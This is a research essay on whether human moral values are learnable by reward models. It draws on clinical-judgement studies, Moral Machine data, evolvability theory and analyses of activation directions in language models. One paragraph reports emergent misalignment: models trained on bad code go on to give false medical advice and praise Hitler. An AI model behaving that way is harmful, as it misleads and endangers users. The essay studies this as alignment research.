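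The distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect would be uncorrelated with simple features only if ordinary cases were as balanced as the philosophers' pairs. Threats, contact, hostility and plans that depend on other people would all have to be equally common in both kinds of case. For the distinction to be as hard to learn as a large parity, small combinations of these features would have to be balanced too. That seems unlikely, but it depends on how people behave, which we can't learn from thought experiments. Even in the remaining 10% of the example, the learner only has to compare who suffers the harm with whom the plan depends on.

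## How much of human judgement do interactions explain?

In 1950 the psychologist Paul Meehl described two true/false test questions that are useless for diagnosis on their own but perfect together. Half of the patients with a disorder answer "true" to each question, and so do half of the people without it. But the patients always give the same answer to both questions, and everyone else gives different answers. This pattern is exclusive-or, the same rule as for the guest's outfit. Meehl called judgements that depend on patterns like this configural, and psychologists spent the following decades looking for such judgements.

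The usual method is to ask how much of the variation in people's judgements comes from main effects and how much from interactions. If features are coded as $+1$ or $-1$ and inputs are uniform, any judgement $f$ is a weighted sum of parities. Parities are uncorrelated with one another, so the variance of $f$ is the sum of the squared weights:

$$\operatorname{Var}(f)=\sum_{i}\hat f(\{i\})^2+\sum_{|S|\ge 2}\hat f(S)^2.$$

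Here $\hat f(S)$ is the average of $f$ times the parity over $S$. The first sum comes from main effects and the second from interactions.

| Rule, on uniform inputs | Variance from main effects |
|---|---|
| Wrong if at least two of three features are present | 75% |
| Deception is wrong, unless agreed to and harmless | 73% |
| Wrong if both of two features are present | 67% |
| Wrong if all of five features are present | 16% |
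| Exclusive-or | 0% |

The fourth rule shows that a rule isn't necessarily hard to learn when interactions explain most of its variance. Main effects explain only 16% of the variance, but each of the five features has a correlation of 1/16 with the verdict, which a learner can detect with a few hundred examples.

### Clinicians reading personality tests

Meehl looked for configural judgement among clinicians who used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients. This questionnaire gives each patient a profile of scores on several scales. According to clinical lore, the two kinds of patient differed more in the pattern of their scores than in any single score. Meehl collected 861 profiles from seven hospitals and clinics, and 29 clinical psychologists rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

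Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, fitted each clinician's ratings with a weighted sum of 11 scale scores. For the typical clinician, the weighted sum correlated at about 0.77 with the ratings, so it explained 59% of their variance. The other 41% comes from interactions, curved responses to single scales, and inconsistency, since a tired or bored clinician may rate the same profile differently on another day.

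Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians, which cancels most of the inconsistency. The correlation rose to 0.89, or 79% of the variance. If errors are independent between clinicians, averaging divides their variance by 29, so they can't plausibly explain most of the remaining fifth. Some of that fifth may come from the rating procedure, because clinicians had to spread their ratings over the whole scale separately for each clinic's patients. But even within the three largest samples, the weighted sum explained only 79 to 88% of the variance in the averaged ratings. The clinicians therefore seem to have shared some habits that a weighted sum doesn't capture.

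Those habits contributed little to accuracy. Ganzach (1998) argues that a nonlinear rule should be judged by whether it explains some of the actual diagnoses that a linear rule doesn't. In Goldberg's data, the nonlinear part of the typical clinician's ratings correlated only 0.08 with the corresponding part of the diagnoses. The linear model of a clinician was even slightly more accurate than the clinician, with a correlation of 0.31 with the diagnosis against 0.28, because the model is perfectly consistent. Goldberg had already tried a range of more complex methods, including the Perceptron, an early neural network. According to the abstract of that 1969 paper, reprinted in Gray (2013), none of them improved on a simple linear function when tested on new cases.

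A reward model, however, has to predict the judge rather than the diagnosis, so interactions in the ratings matter even if they are mistakes. In *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, Ganzach reanalysed Meehl's data and found some of these interactions. He argued that earlier work had missed them for lack of good nonlinear models. His models added a profile's scatter, meaning how widely its scores are spread, and fitted the ratings better than the linear model did.

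Scatter is closely related to exclusive-or, because the spread of two yes/no features is zero when they agree and positive when they differ. For 11 scales, the variance of a profile contains the product of every pair of scales, 55 products in all, each with the same weight. Testing those products separately means looking for 55 small effects, but a researcher who thinks of scatter needs to test only one feature.

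Results were similar for other experts. Radiologists who judged from X-ray signs whether stomach ulcers were malignant often used combinations of signs, but a weighted sum of the signs still predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses. Robyn Dawes's *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* showed that even the choice of weights may matter little. An equally weighted sum of graduate applicants' qualifications had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings that faculty later gave them, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgements. But predicting the ratings better than the committee did doesn't tell us how the committee made its judgements.

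### Millions of decisions about crashes

The largest dataset on moral judgement comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone must die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, such as the number and age of the potential victims and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers calculated each factor's main effect on the probability of being spared.

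Some of these effects are very large. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, so when a young group faced an old one, people saved the young group about three times in four. A learner could notice a preference of that size after a handful of decisions. The preferences for saving humans over animals and more lives over fewer were also among the strongest. The researchers had survey answers from 492,921 visitors, and dividing these visitors by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion did not reverse the direction of any preference.

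If the verdict had been a parity of the nine factors, all nine main effects would have been close to zero. But large main effects don't rule out interactions. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) looked for interactions in 15,226,477 of the decisions, all of them choices between two groups of pedestrians.

Their basic model gives each of 20 kinds of character a weight and adds up the weights on each side, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. The difference between the two totals determines the probability of each choice, as in the Bradley–Terry model. They compared this model with a neural network that could combine the same information in any way, and with a lookup table that predicts the majority's choice in each dilemma.

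| Model | Share of decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum with 22 weights | 75.6% |
| The same, with two- and three-way interactions | 75.7–75.9% |
| The weighted sum plus six hand-made comparisons | 76.0% |
| The weighted sum after four rounds of additions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Lookup table | 80.4% |

The weighted sum achieves 84% of the lookup table's improvement over a coin flip. In the second row, the researchers started with every two- and three-way interaction, 1,562 features in all, and gained at most 0.3 percentage points. The neural network gained 1.2 points, so it captured something that this search missed, and the small gain in the second row is not strong evidence that interactions hardly matter.

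Agrawal and colleagues identified it by looking for dilemmas where the weighted sum disagreed with the network, rather than with the raw data, because the largest disagreements with the raw data are often noise. In the most extreme case, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans and save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% chose to kill the humans, so the 99.4% figure was probably a data error.

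The weighted sum's overall accuracy was close to the network's, but the cases where they disagreed were more informative. The weighted sum was badly wrong when a human was crossing illegally and the car would have to swerve into an animal to save them, because the penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving together outweighed the difference between human and animal. In one such dilemma, it predicted that 70% of people would let the human die, but only 30% of the 2,541 respondents did.

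The researchers fixed this by adding a feature for whether the dilemma sets humans against animals, and similar ones for comparisons such as old against young. They describe these features as at least as complex as twenty-way interactions of the original inputs, because a model has to check every kind of character to know that one side contains only humans and the other only animals. Unlike in a twenty-way parity, though, the presence of a human or an animal is informative by itself. The original network could apparently construct these features itself, since with enough data it did as well as a network that received them as inputs.

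Later rounds revealed smaller exceptions, which the researchers tested in preregistered experiments with new participants. People were less protective of criminals than of other humans. When the alternative was saving a dog, they saved a criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than they saved a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary adult, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. In the original data, most people chose the dog when the criminal was crossing illegally. In the new experiment, the preference for humans over animals weakened but did not reverse.

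A second exception concerned children crossing illegally. In the original data, adding an adult to both groups made people about 12 points less likely to save the group with the child, but made little difference when the child was crossing legally. A weighted sum can't produce this effect, because adding the same person to both sides cancels out. Three of the four predicted differences were significant in the new experiment, but the published table shows them in the opposite direction, with the adult's presence helping the child's group. Either the table's column headings are swapped or the experiment didn't replicate the original effect.

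### Blame and exceptions to rules

Studies of blame vary what a person intended and what happened as a result. Fiery Cushman found in 2008 that people judge whether an act was wrong mainly from the agent's state of mind, but that blame and punishment also depend on whether the agent caused harm. He also found an interaction in which harm reduces blame. If someone tries to harm a victim and fails, people blame them less when the victim comes to the same harm by independent means than when no harm occurs. Because harm can raise or lower blame depending on what caused it, a learner that looked only at whether harm occurred might find a weak effect or none, but the agent's intention and causal role would both still predict blame.

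In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied exceptions to three rules: don't cut in line, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't cannonball into the pool at a summer camp. Their dataset, MoralExceptQA, contains 148 short scenarios from experiments with 403, 360 and 149 participants in the United States. The scenarios vary in who benefits from breaking the rule, who suffers, and whether breaking the rule defeats its purpose.

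The first two considerations often have obvious main effects. Only 5% of participants would let someone skip a queue because their flight leaves in three hours, but 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order first. Only 3% would let a man break all his neighbour's windows for $100, but 87% would let him paint over a mural made by the neighbour's daughter if a stranger would otherwise kill the man's son.

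A rule's purpose can create an interaction closer to exclusive-or. In some scenarios the camp bans cannonballs because splashes ruin the children's art, and in others because the noise distracts the children. One small girl makes a big splash but no loud noise, so her jump defeats the purpose of the first ban but not the second. Whether a jump does harm therefore depends on whether its effects match the reason for the ban, as with the guest's outfit. This is still a two-way interaction, and other features keep their main effects. For example, 70% of participants would let a child jump in to escape a bee.

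Jin and colleagues also tested how well language models predicted the majority's verdicts. They used the F1 score, which combines how many exceptions a model recognises with how many it wrongly allows, and averaged it over both verdicts. Random guessing scored 49. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, scored 54, or 64 when the researchers first asked it about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose. Its accuracy rose only from 64% to 66%, because the main effect of the questions was to stop it from rejecting nearly every exception. Even with these questions, it scored 54 on the pool scenarios. It did worse than random guessing when asked directly about a rule's purpose.

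These scores only describe models from 2022 and earlier. They also measure what the models could do without training on these scenarios, so they are weak evidence about whether preference training could teach the missing distinction. They do suggest that matching an act to the purpose of a rule was harder for those models than recognising harm, at which InstructGPT did much better than chance.

### What a good linear fit can hide

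A weighted sum can fit judgements well even when people don't add anything up. Suppose someone rates a wrong by multiplying how much harm it did by how strongly the person intended it, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Writing $a$ and $b$ for the differences from the average rating of 3, the judgement is

$$(3+a)(3+b) = 9 + 3a + 3b + ab.$$

If all ratings are equally common and the two ratings are independent, the terms $3a$ and $3b$ each have a variance of 18, and the interaction $ab$ has a variance of 4. Main effects therefore explain 90% of the variance in a judgement made entirely by multiplying the two ratings. Goldberg warned that models like his predict clinicians' judgements well but probably don't explain well how clinicians reach them.

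This matters less for learning from averages than for psychology, because a learner that needs main effects can use them whatever mental process produced them. The more serious problem is that researchers tend to choose features to measure that already have main effects. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, explains that linear models of this kind use predictors coded so that each one consistently raises or lowers the outcome. Meehl's two test questions couldn't be coded this way, because neither has a consistent direction.

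Moral experiments involve a similar selection. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* describes an experiment in which people decide which of two patients gets the only ventilator. The experiment draws eight patient attributes uniformly and independently, which makes it a fair test for parities over those attributes. But the researchers took the attributes from earlier literature and linked them to ethical principles, so they started with features that people already think of as reasons. They would be unlikely to include a feature such as shoelace colour, which matters only in combination with a promise.

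The available answers can also shape the main effects. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the apparent preference in the Moral Machine data for treating some lives as worth more than others comes from the experiment's forced choices. A large, easily learned main effect can still be a poor guide to what people want.

Within these limits, the Moral Machine data show that high-order interactions among the listed features can't dominate judgements about these crashes. The lookup table captures any rule that people share, including a parity, because it treats every dilemma separately. It beats the weighted sum by 4.8 percentage points. In dilemmas where a parity settled the verdict and everyone agreed, the lookup table would always be right and the weighted sum would be right half the time. Such dilemmas could therefore make up at most 9.6%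 of the decisions. If people agreed only 80% of the time, as they did on average, the limit would be about 16%. The true limits are lower, because the researchers tested the lookup table on the same decisions they used to build it, which inflates its score.

This ceiling applies only to patterns that people share. If every visitor followed a different parity, their choices in any one dilemma would split about evenly, and the lookup table would do no better than a coin flip. Some of the 19.6% of decisions it gets wrong could in principle have this kind of hidden structure. Meehl's data are more useful here because every clinician rated all 861 profiles, so Goldberg could fit a separate model to each one. A weighted sum explained most of the typical clinician's ratings, so those clinicians weren't following private parities of the MMPI scales.

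The ceiling also depends on how often the website generated each kind of dilemma. A parity confined to one decision in a thousand would barely affect overall accuracy, even though it would cover about 15,000 decisions in a dataset of this size.

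## Does the way people acquire values rule out hard ones?

Data on people's judgements can fail to reveal a parity that affects one decision in a thousand. An argument about how people acquire values might rule out even these rare parities, by showing that the process can't produce parities at all.

The argument starts with natural selection, which gave people innate drives such as hunger, fear and attachment to their children. Selection favours a drive according to how well it works on average, and a process that depends only on averages can't reliably arrive at a large parity. People then develop their adult values from these drives by learning from experience and from one another, and this learning supposedly also depends on averages. The claim about evolution has a good mathematical theory behind it, but the claim about learning is much less well supported.

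### Evolution as a learner

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats evolution as a restricted form of learning. Every situation $x$ has a best response $f(x)$, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and an organism's genes determine its actual response $r(x)$. The organism gains a point whenever the two agree and loses one whenever they differ, so its average score is

$$\mathrm{Perf}_f(r) = \mathbb{E}_x[f(x)\,r(x)],$$

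the correlation between what it does and what it should do. In each generation, a limited number of mutants face a sample of situations. If any of them beats the current version by more than a set tolerance, one of those mutants replaces it. If none does, a version that scores about the same carries on. Valiant calls a class of ideal responses evolvable if this process reaches a nearly perfect score from any starting point, whichever member of the class is the ideal one, using polynomial numbers of generations and organisms.

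Suppose one animal should flee when a shape is large, close and moving, and another should flee when an odd number of these three conditions are true. Each condition is true half the time, independently of the others. The table shows how four simple rules score for each animal.

| The animal flees when the shape is | Score if all three signs matter together | Score if an odd number should trigger flight |
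|---|---|---|
| anything at all | −0.75 | 0 |
| large | 0.25 | 0 |
| large and close | 0.75 | 0 |
| large, close and moving | 1 | 0.25 |

The first animal's score rises with every condition it adds. It may pick up useless conditions, because fleeing only when it is windy scores 0, which beats fleeing from everything. But once the three real conditions are in place, dropping the wind condition raises the score, so selection removes it. Valiant proved that rules of the form "all of these features" are evolvable on uniform inputs. With 100 features and a target score of 0.9, his proof uses about 700 generations, ignoring constants, and on the order of $10^{18}$ experiences per mutant. A tighter proof might need far fewer experiences, but a polynomial bound doesn't guarantee that real animals had enough time.

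The second animal gains nothing until its rule involves all three features. For a parity of ten features, even the rule "flee when all ten are present" scores within 0.002 of zero. Valiant showed that the class of all parities isn't evolvable on uniform inputs, because comparing mutants reveals only what statistical queries could reveal. He concedes that parities may look biologically unnatural, and counts this as a prediction of his theory.

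Feldman showed in 2008 exactly which classes are evolvable. In Reyzin's statement of the theorem, a class is evolvable if and only if correlational statistical queries are enough to learn it efficiently. One direction follows from how selection compares mutants. For the other, Feldman designed an evolutionary process that simulates the queries, so it can carry out any algorithm based on them.

This theorem connects evolution to reward models. If a class of drives could evolve, some efficient procedure can learn the same class from correlations, given the same features and the same mix of situations. Gradient descent on a particular network may not be that procedure, but the class doesn't face the general obstacle that makes parities hard to learn.

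### What the argument assumes

The conclusion about parities still holds under several reasonable changes to the model. Feldman showed that if responses can be graded and fitness depends on the squared error, evolution can learn whatever general statistical queries can learn, but general queries can't find parities on uniform inputs either. Sexual reproduction turns the process into many correlational queries in parallel, according to a 2011 theorem by Varun Kanade that Reyzin describes. This can reduce the number of generations, but it doesn't change the kind of query. The best response can also change over time. Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan proved in *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) that every evolvable class stays evolvable if the target drifts slowly enough. For one family of weighted sums of 100 features, with an error parameter of 0.1, the tolerable drift is on the order of one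 situation in a thousand per generation.

Other assumptions matter more, including the size of the parity. The theorem about parities covers every size, and evolution could find a small one by luck. A population of 100,000 over 250,000 generations produces 25 billion individuals. If each tried one rule, they could test all 166 million three-way parities on 1,000 features about 150 times. But even if every individual tried a different rule, they would cover less than 0.2% of the ten-way parities on 100 features. So even on generous assumptions, the argument from evolution rules out only fairly large parities. It is strongest for rare situations, because a drive that matters in one situation in a thousand changes the average score by at most 0.002. The data on human judgement are also weakest for these situations.

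Evolution can also work in stages, and I think this is the most serious gap.

Suppose an animal's ancestors once benefited from detecting whether two calls matched and later, for unrelated reasons, from detecting whether two scents matched. A new drive could then respond when exactly one of these matches is present. This drive computes a parity of four original features, but it only has to combine two existing detectors. Valiant calls such a sequence "evolvable target pursuit" and argues that it can build circuits of any complexity as long as each layer is beneficial by itself. A reward model trained only on final judgements gets no training signal for the earlier layers, so a drive that was easy to evolve could still be hard to learn from those judgements.

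Valiant also leaves open whether real evolution is more powerful than his model. He conjectures that any extra power is limited to what an efficient learner can do with individual examples. But such a learner can find a noiseless parity by Gaussian elimination, so the conjecture wouldn't rule out parities. There is little experimental evidence either way. Fidalgo and Ye simulated the model on six classes of rules, including parities, in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025), and they describe the framework as largely untested.

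### A few narrow channels

The LessWrong post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* makes a different argument, based on evolution. It argues that small genetic changes have to be able to adjust one aspect of behaviour at a time, so evolution routed motivation through a few narrow channels. The post claims that human values are learnable only because of this compression, and that their inconsistency is what lossy compression would produce.

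Its numbers come from a result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng about learning a goal by watching an expert. The goal is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, and the learner succeeds if the number of demonstrations $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error, $\delta$ is the chance of failure, and $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the expert plans. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives these figures.

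| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Planning about 10 steps ahead | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| Planning about 100 steps ahead | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post treats the bottom right figure, rounded to 20 billion, as the minimum number of demonstrations that complex values would require, and concludes that a bottleneck reduces this number by a factor of about 200. But Abbeel and Ng proved only that this many demonstrations are enough, so fewer might also work. The planning horizon also matters nearly as much as the number of features, since shortening it from 100 steps to 10 divides every figure by 100.

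A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the learner already has the right features and only needs their weights. That is the easy case for learning from averages, where the effort required grows only slightly faster than $k$. But a single channel could carry a ten-way parity. The formula would count it as one dimension if the learner already had that parity as a feature, but otherwise the parity would be almost impossible to find. The number of channels therefore doesn't determine whether values are hard in the statistical query sense.

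One commenter supports the post by pointing to single directions inside language models that seem to represent goodness. Another answers that such a direction relies on everything the model already understands. For example, a model may have one direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. In a separate reply, a commenter questions whether the genetic bottleneck matters, because any effective learning algorithm needs a strong bias towards simplicity anyway.

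The post proposes testing how well people's choices can be predicted from increasing numbers of pairwise comparisons. If values have about ten dimensions, prediction accuracy should level off at around 150 comparisons. The test would be informative about the additive part of people's values, but a hidden parity would look like noise, so accuracy could level off at the same point with or without one.

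### Simple drives and complicated values

Adult values may be complex even if innate drives are simple. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's reward systems, argues this by analogy with AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess. Its reward was $+1$ for a win, $-1$ for a loss and 0 for a draw. After training, its preferences between board positions contained millions of bits of detail. Byrnes thinks people likewise have a fairly short innate reward function that shapes extraordinarily complicated adult preferences through years of experience.

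This means we can't infer simple values from simple drives, but it isn't evidence for hard values. AlphaZero acquired its preferences by gradient descent, so complicated preferences of that kind are learnable from averages in at least one setting. That setting made learning easier because the program chose which games to play, and its search ahead from each position gave it a better estimate to learn from long before the game ended. A reward model trained only on pairs of positions, each labeled with the one AlphaZero preferred, would have neither advantage.

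Whether people could learn a parity from experience depends on how brains learn. If brains adjust gradually to average reward, the limits on statistical queries apply to them too. But people also remember and reason about single episodes, and nothing in the theory restricts this kind of learning to averages.

### What people find easy to learn

Psychologists have tested how well people learn parities. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins asked people to sort eight objects into two groups of four and told them after each attempt whether they were right. The objects differed in three yes/no features, such as size, colour and shape. There are six essentially different ways to make such a split. In 2000 Jacob Feldman (not Vitaly Feldman, who proved the theorem on evolvability) compared how hard a grouping is to learn with the length of the shortest rule for it that uses only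 "and", "or" and "not".

| Category | Largest correlation with one feature | Order of difficulty for people | Feature mentions in the shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1 | easiest | 1 |
| Exclusive-or of two features | 0 | second | 4 |
| Majority of three, and two other irregular types | 1/2 | third | 6 |
| Parity of three features | 0 | hardest | 10 |

People found the three-way parity hardest, as the argument from origins would predict. But they found exclusive-or easier than the majority rule, and a learner that looked for correlations with single features would find it harder. Jacob Feldman found, across dozens of categories with three or four features, that difficulty increased roughly with the length of the shortest rule defining the category. By that measure, a ten-way parity needs at least 100 feature mentions. That is a long rule, but its length grows only with the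 square of the number of features, far more slowly than the number of candidates a correlational learner has to search.

Explicit rules probably explain the difference. J. David Smith and colleagues gave the same categories to rhesus monkeys in 2004, and the monkeys found exclusive-or very difficult. Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues reported in 2013 that people's advantage on exclusive-or depended on instructions encouraging them to look for a rule. None of these experiments tests the search through a large pool of features, because the participants had only three or four to consider.

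A more optimistic argument is that people and machines learn ordinary morality early. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that values are easy to learn and that an AI will understand them well before it has dangerous capabilities. They point out that language models' moral judgements already agree closely with common sense. Other optimists add that small children can tell whether things have gone as they wanted long before they can make them go that way.

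Transmission between generations supports this view. A child who received 100 corrections a day for ten years would have 365,000 labelled cases, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.005 but not one of 0.0005. A norm that produced only correlations as small as the second would disappear within a generation, unless adults explained it or children learned it some other way. But early learning is evidence mainly about common cases. A learner that had learned only a default that is right 99.5% of the time would also seem to have learned morality early, even if the exceptions followed a parity function.

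### Teachers who label the steps

Children also hear much more than whether an act was right or wrong. An adult who tells a child off may mention that someone got hurt, that it was an accident, or that the other person had asked the child to stop. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves that labels of this kind can make very complicated targets learnable.

In Daniely's setting, each example comes with a list of $n$ yes/no labels, which form a hierarchy that the learner doesn't know. First-level labels are simple functions of the input, and labels at each higher level are simple functions of labels from the level below. A function is simple if it is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most $K$ whose coefficients aren't too large and whose value stays away from zero. This includes any function of $K$ yes/no features. Daniely proves that, for fixed $K$, a residual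 network (one whose layers add their output to their input) can learn all the labels when gradient descent trains it one layer at a time. The number of examples, the size of the network and the training time are all polynomial.

The training data doesn't have to show which labels are built from which others. For instance, the theorem would apply if every example of a 100-feature parity came with the features and the running parities as labels. In the Random Hierarchy Model, by contrast, the learner gets only the final label and has to find the hidden groups from faint correlations. The hierarchy can also be very deep. Daniely shows that for any circuit of polynomial size, there is a learnable hierarchy in which one label equals the circuit's output. As far as he knows, earlier results covered only targets that much shallower circuits could compute.

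Daniely argues that real labels probably form such a hierarchy, because human teachers label simple things as well as complex ones. Someone who teaches a learner to recognise cars can also point out wheels, windows and curves. He suggests that the internet amounts to an enormous collection of such labels, and that this partly explains the success of language models.

He backs this up with a simplified model of a teacher. The teacher's brain is a circuit with $r$ layers of $d$ neurons, each of which depends on $K$ neurons in the layer below. The target depends on a few neurons in the top layer and could be as hard as a cipher, in which case final verdicts alone would probably be useless. But the teacher also supplies $q$ extra labels per layer. Each is a majority vote among $k$ randomly chosen neurons, some with their votes reversed. Daniely proves that the labels almost certainly form a learnable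 hierarchy once $q$ is somewhat larger than

$$k^2\, d\, \log|\mathcal X|,$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible inputs. Each vote is correlated with the neurons that took part in it, so a learner can recover one neuron's value by combining all the votes it took part in. With those values, the next layer is a simple function of what the learner already knows.

With 1,000 neurons per layer, votes among three neurons and no restriction on the inputs, the model's formula requires the teacher to supply about six million labels per layer, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The labels have to cover every layer, including processing that people are presumably unaware of. Every training example also has to carry all its labels, and Daniely acknowledges that real examples usually come with just one. A preference comparison is an extreme case, since its only label is the final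 choice. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that children, who get a running commentary, could learn values that are hard to learn from verdicts. This weakens the argument from origins, because people could have acquired such values by ordinary teaching.

### Inborn features and explained rules

People may also start with better features than a network does. Valiant describes an organism's knowledge as what its ancestors learned over billions of years plus what it has learned since conception. If evolution directed children's attention to ten socially important features, a child could test all 120 three-way parities on them. A network choosing among 10,000 features would have about 170 billion to test. So a distinction that every four-year-old makes could still be hard for a learner without the same inborn interests. Valiant suggests that training data for machines may need to cover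 what humans inherited through evolution as well as what they learn in a lifetime.

Explanation can help even more. Daniely notes that a learner with a full description of the target doesn't need to search for it. One person could tell another which ten features a parity depends on, even though neither could have found them from examples.

Some societies pass on rules with this structure. Many Aboriginal Australian societies have two halves, called moieties, and require people to marry into the other half, so whether a marriage is proper is an exclusive-or of the partners' moieties. If the halves are equal in size, neither partner's moiety alone predicts whether a marriage is proper. Children learn the rule because adults state it, whereas a learner that saw only which marriages people approved of, along with 10,000 facts about each couple, would have about 50 million pairs of facts to consider.

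## Does pretraining change which goals count as simple?

Suppose Tom knows one secret about Mara and one about Lee, and tells one of them one of the secrets. Telling Lee's secret to Mara or Mara's secret to Lee is a betrayal, but telling either of them their own secret isn't. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the secret nor the listener alone predicts whether Tom did wrong. As with the marriage rule based on moieties, a learner with 10,000 facts about each story would have to search about 50 million pairs of facts.

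Developers build a reward model from a language model that has already learned to predict large amounts of text, so it starts with learned features rather than separate facts. If the language model has a feature for betrayal, disapproval of Tom matches that single feature, and a learner can find it among 10,000 others by taking 10,000 averages. How hard a goal is for a reward model to learn therefore depends on whether the goal correlates with anything the language model already represents.

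### How predicting text supplies concepts

In a novel, a betrayal often leads to an angry "how could you?" or a friend who stops calling. A language model that can tell betrayals from harmless disclosures will better predict the text that follows, so that text acts as a label for the earlier events.

Pretraining is also gradient descent, so if angry replies were the only clue, the language model would have as much trouble with Tom's secrets as a reward model would. But a language model can also learn from text in easier steps. To choose between "Mara blamed her" and "Mara blamed herself", it has to work out whether two words refer to the same person, and it practices this constantly on ordinary text. Once the model can detect that match, betrayal is a simple function of it, because the model only has to check whether someone told a secret to a person other than its owner. Models probably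 learn many concepts from text in this way, as Daniely suggested.

Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers called activations. The list has 2,048 entries in the small model Gemma-2B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. According to the linear representation hypothesis, features correspond to directions in this space, so a weighted sum of the entries indicates how strongly a feature is present. A reward model's final layer scores an answer with exactly this kind of sum, $w\cdot\phi(A)$, where $\phi(A)$ stands for the activations on answer A. If the weights $w$ start at zero, the first gradient step on them is

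$$-\nabla_w L = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,(\phi(A)-\phi(B))\,\big].$$

Each entry of the first training update measures how strongly people's choices vary with one of the activations. If the goal lies along a direction the model already has, the update points towards it. If nothing in the activations correlates with the goal, training has to build the missing feature by changing earlier layers, which is as hard as training any other network to learn a parity.

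A feature can also be present but hard to read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes features that a layer stores as directions from features that a weighted sum can recover, and shows a quantitative gap between the two.

### Do values correspond to directions?

Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, looked for a direction that represents wellbeing. They used about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios that crowdworkers had ranked by pleasantness, such as eating a sour apple versus eating a capsule of laundry detergent. They applied principal component analysis, which finds, without labels, the directions along which a set of activations varies most. In one OpenAI embedding model, the top direction alone ranked 73.9% of test pairs correctly. BERT-large, an older language model, had reached 74.6% after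 training on the full labelled training set. With 300 directions, weighted using labels, the best accuracy was 81.84%.

Once the direction is known, labels are needed only to determine which end of it is pleasant. At 73.9% accuracy, a majority vote over 11 labelled pairs would identify the pleasant end correctly about 96% of the time. However, the crowdworkers wrote the scenarios to differ in pleasantness, so it isn't very surprising that pleasantness was the main way they varied. The direction might be much less prominent in ordinary text.

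Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, applied the same method to 550,000 preference comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. For each comparison, they took the difference $z$ between the activations on the chosen and rejected answers, and found the directions along which $z$ varied most. They tested the top 100 directions on comparisons that each concerned one quality, such as humour or scientific rigour, using five labelled comparisons per quality to weight the directions. The table compares these weighted directions with a single direction trained on all the choices, and with random directions weighted in the same way.

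| Source of the activations | One trained direction | Random directions | Principal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama3-8B reward model | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

People's choices have almost no influence on which directions this method finds, because swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns $z$ into $-z$ and leaves $zz^\top$, which the method averages, unchanged. So although accuracy stopped improving beyond about 100 directions, this doesn't show that human preferences have only about 100 dimensions. The result is mainly about how answers differ in the model's activations, and it shows that several kinds of preference line up with those differences. For Gemma-2B, random directions provided most of the improvement over the single trained direction, so much of the gain came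 from adapting to each quality. Two of the three models were already reward models, so earlier preference training may have created some of the directions.

*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) makes the stronger claim that preference training changes only a few directions in the middle layers. Chaudhury copied activations from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the original version and measured how much more strongly it favoured the answers people had chosen. Copying four principal components had nearly the same effect as copying everything. The evidence is thin, because the experiment used one pair of small models and 80 comparisons. The paper also gives two very different figures for the share of variance those components explain, about 15% in the text and 0.986 in a table.

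Research on emergent misalignment suggests the same thing. According to a commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, models trained to write bad code also start giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler, and often only one or a few directions control the change. If so, these models already had something like a general feature for bad behaviour, and training on one kind of example was enough to turn it up. The commenter suggests that a general feature for good behaviour could be equally easy to turn up.

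### Many values and many people

If each value already has its own direction, adding more values makes each one only slightly harder to learn. Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values*, prove a version of this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their setting there are $K$ values. Examples that express a value form a cluster on one side of its direction, and examples that oppose it form a cluster on the other side. With $Q$ training examples per cluster, the error on new examples is at most

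$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}.$$

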